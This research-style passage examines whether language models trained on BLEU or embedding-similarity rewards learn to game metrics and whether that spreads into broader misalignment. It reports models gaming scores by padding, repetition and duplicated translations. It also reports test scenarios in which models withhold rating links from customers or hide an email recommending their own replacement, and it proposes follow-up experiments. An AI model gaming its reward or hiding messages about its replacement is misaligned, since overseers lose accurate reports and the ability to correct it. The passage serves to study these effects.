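A model trained on BLEU usually gets ordinary requests that don't mention the score or the reference, and nobody has shown it how to cheat. BLEU training led Qwen to open many of its answers with "Certainly!", but nothing in the prompts suggested that this was forbidden or dishonest. Qwen may have drifted towards a style that scored well, without representing it as cheating. If emergent misalignment depends on the model associating its behaviour with cheating, this kind of drift should spread to other behaviour less than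 the hacks that Taylor and MacDiarmid studied.

This argument is plausible but untested, and it doesn't cover every exploit of a text score. The critics learned to repeat one criticism to raise their similarity reward, and the small model learned to write every translation twice, both without any examples. A capable model might recognise such behaviour as cheating, especially if it reasons before it answers and can guess how its answers are graded. Nobody seems to have checked whether the critics or the small model behaved differently on unrelated tasks.

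Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide some evidence from training that didn't deliberately teach models to cheat. They compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training data included maths and coding problems with answers a program could check, and some of the training also used reward models. The tests covered eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a customer-service agent can avoid bad ratings by withholding the rating link from angry customers. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

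In all four pairs, the model gamed these tests more often after reinforcement learning, with relative increases between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent on the coding tests but only 43 per cent on the others, which would take a rate of 20 per cent to about 29 per cent. Part of the rise may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. The larger effect on code suggests that gaming spreads most easily to tasks like those in training. For a model trained on BLEU, the first tasks to check would therefore be other writing tasks with a measure that the model can game.

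No published study seems to have trained a model on BLEU, ROUGE or embedding similarity and then tested it for deception, sabotage or gaming on other tasks. The closest experiments tested for other side effects. Chang and colleagues measured the factual accuracy of their BLEU-trained models, and *RLSR* tested its embedding-trained models on knowledge, reasoning and other skills. A model could do well on all of these tests and still have learned to game a visible metric.

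The missing experiment would take fairly few resources, because Chang and colleagues have released their BLEU-trained models. Researchers could compare these with the starting models and with versions trained by SFT or on random rewards, using the same prompts. They would need to test the models on writing tasks that specify an exploitable metric and on questions about the model's conduct that mention no metric. The conduct questions need a large sample, since a serious problem may be rare. If a model misbehaved in 1 per cent of its answers, a sample of 300 independent answers would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing no example.

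Researchers could also examine a model's activations, as Meek and colleagues did. If a BLEU-trained model's activations moved in the direction associated with cheating when it padded an answer, the model would probably be representing the padding as a form of cheating. If they did not, simple drift would be a more likely explanation, although a direction found in one model's coding work might not capture how another model represents cheating in prose.
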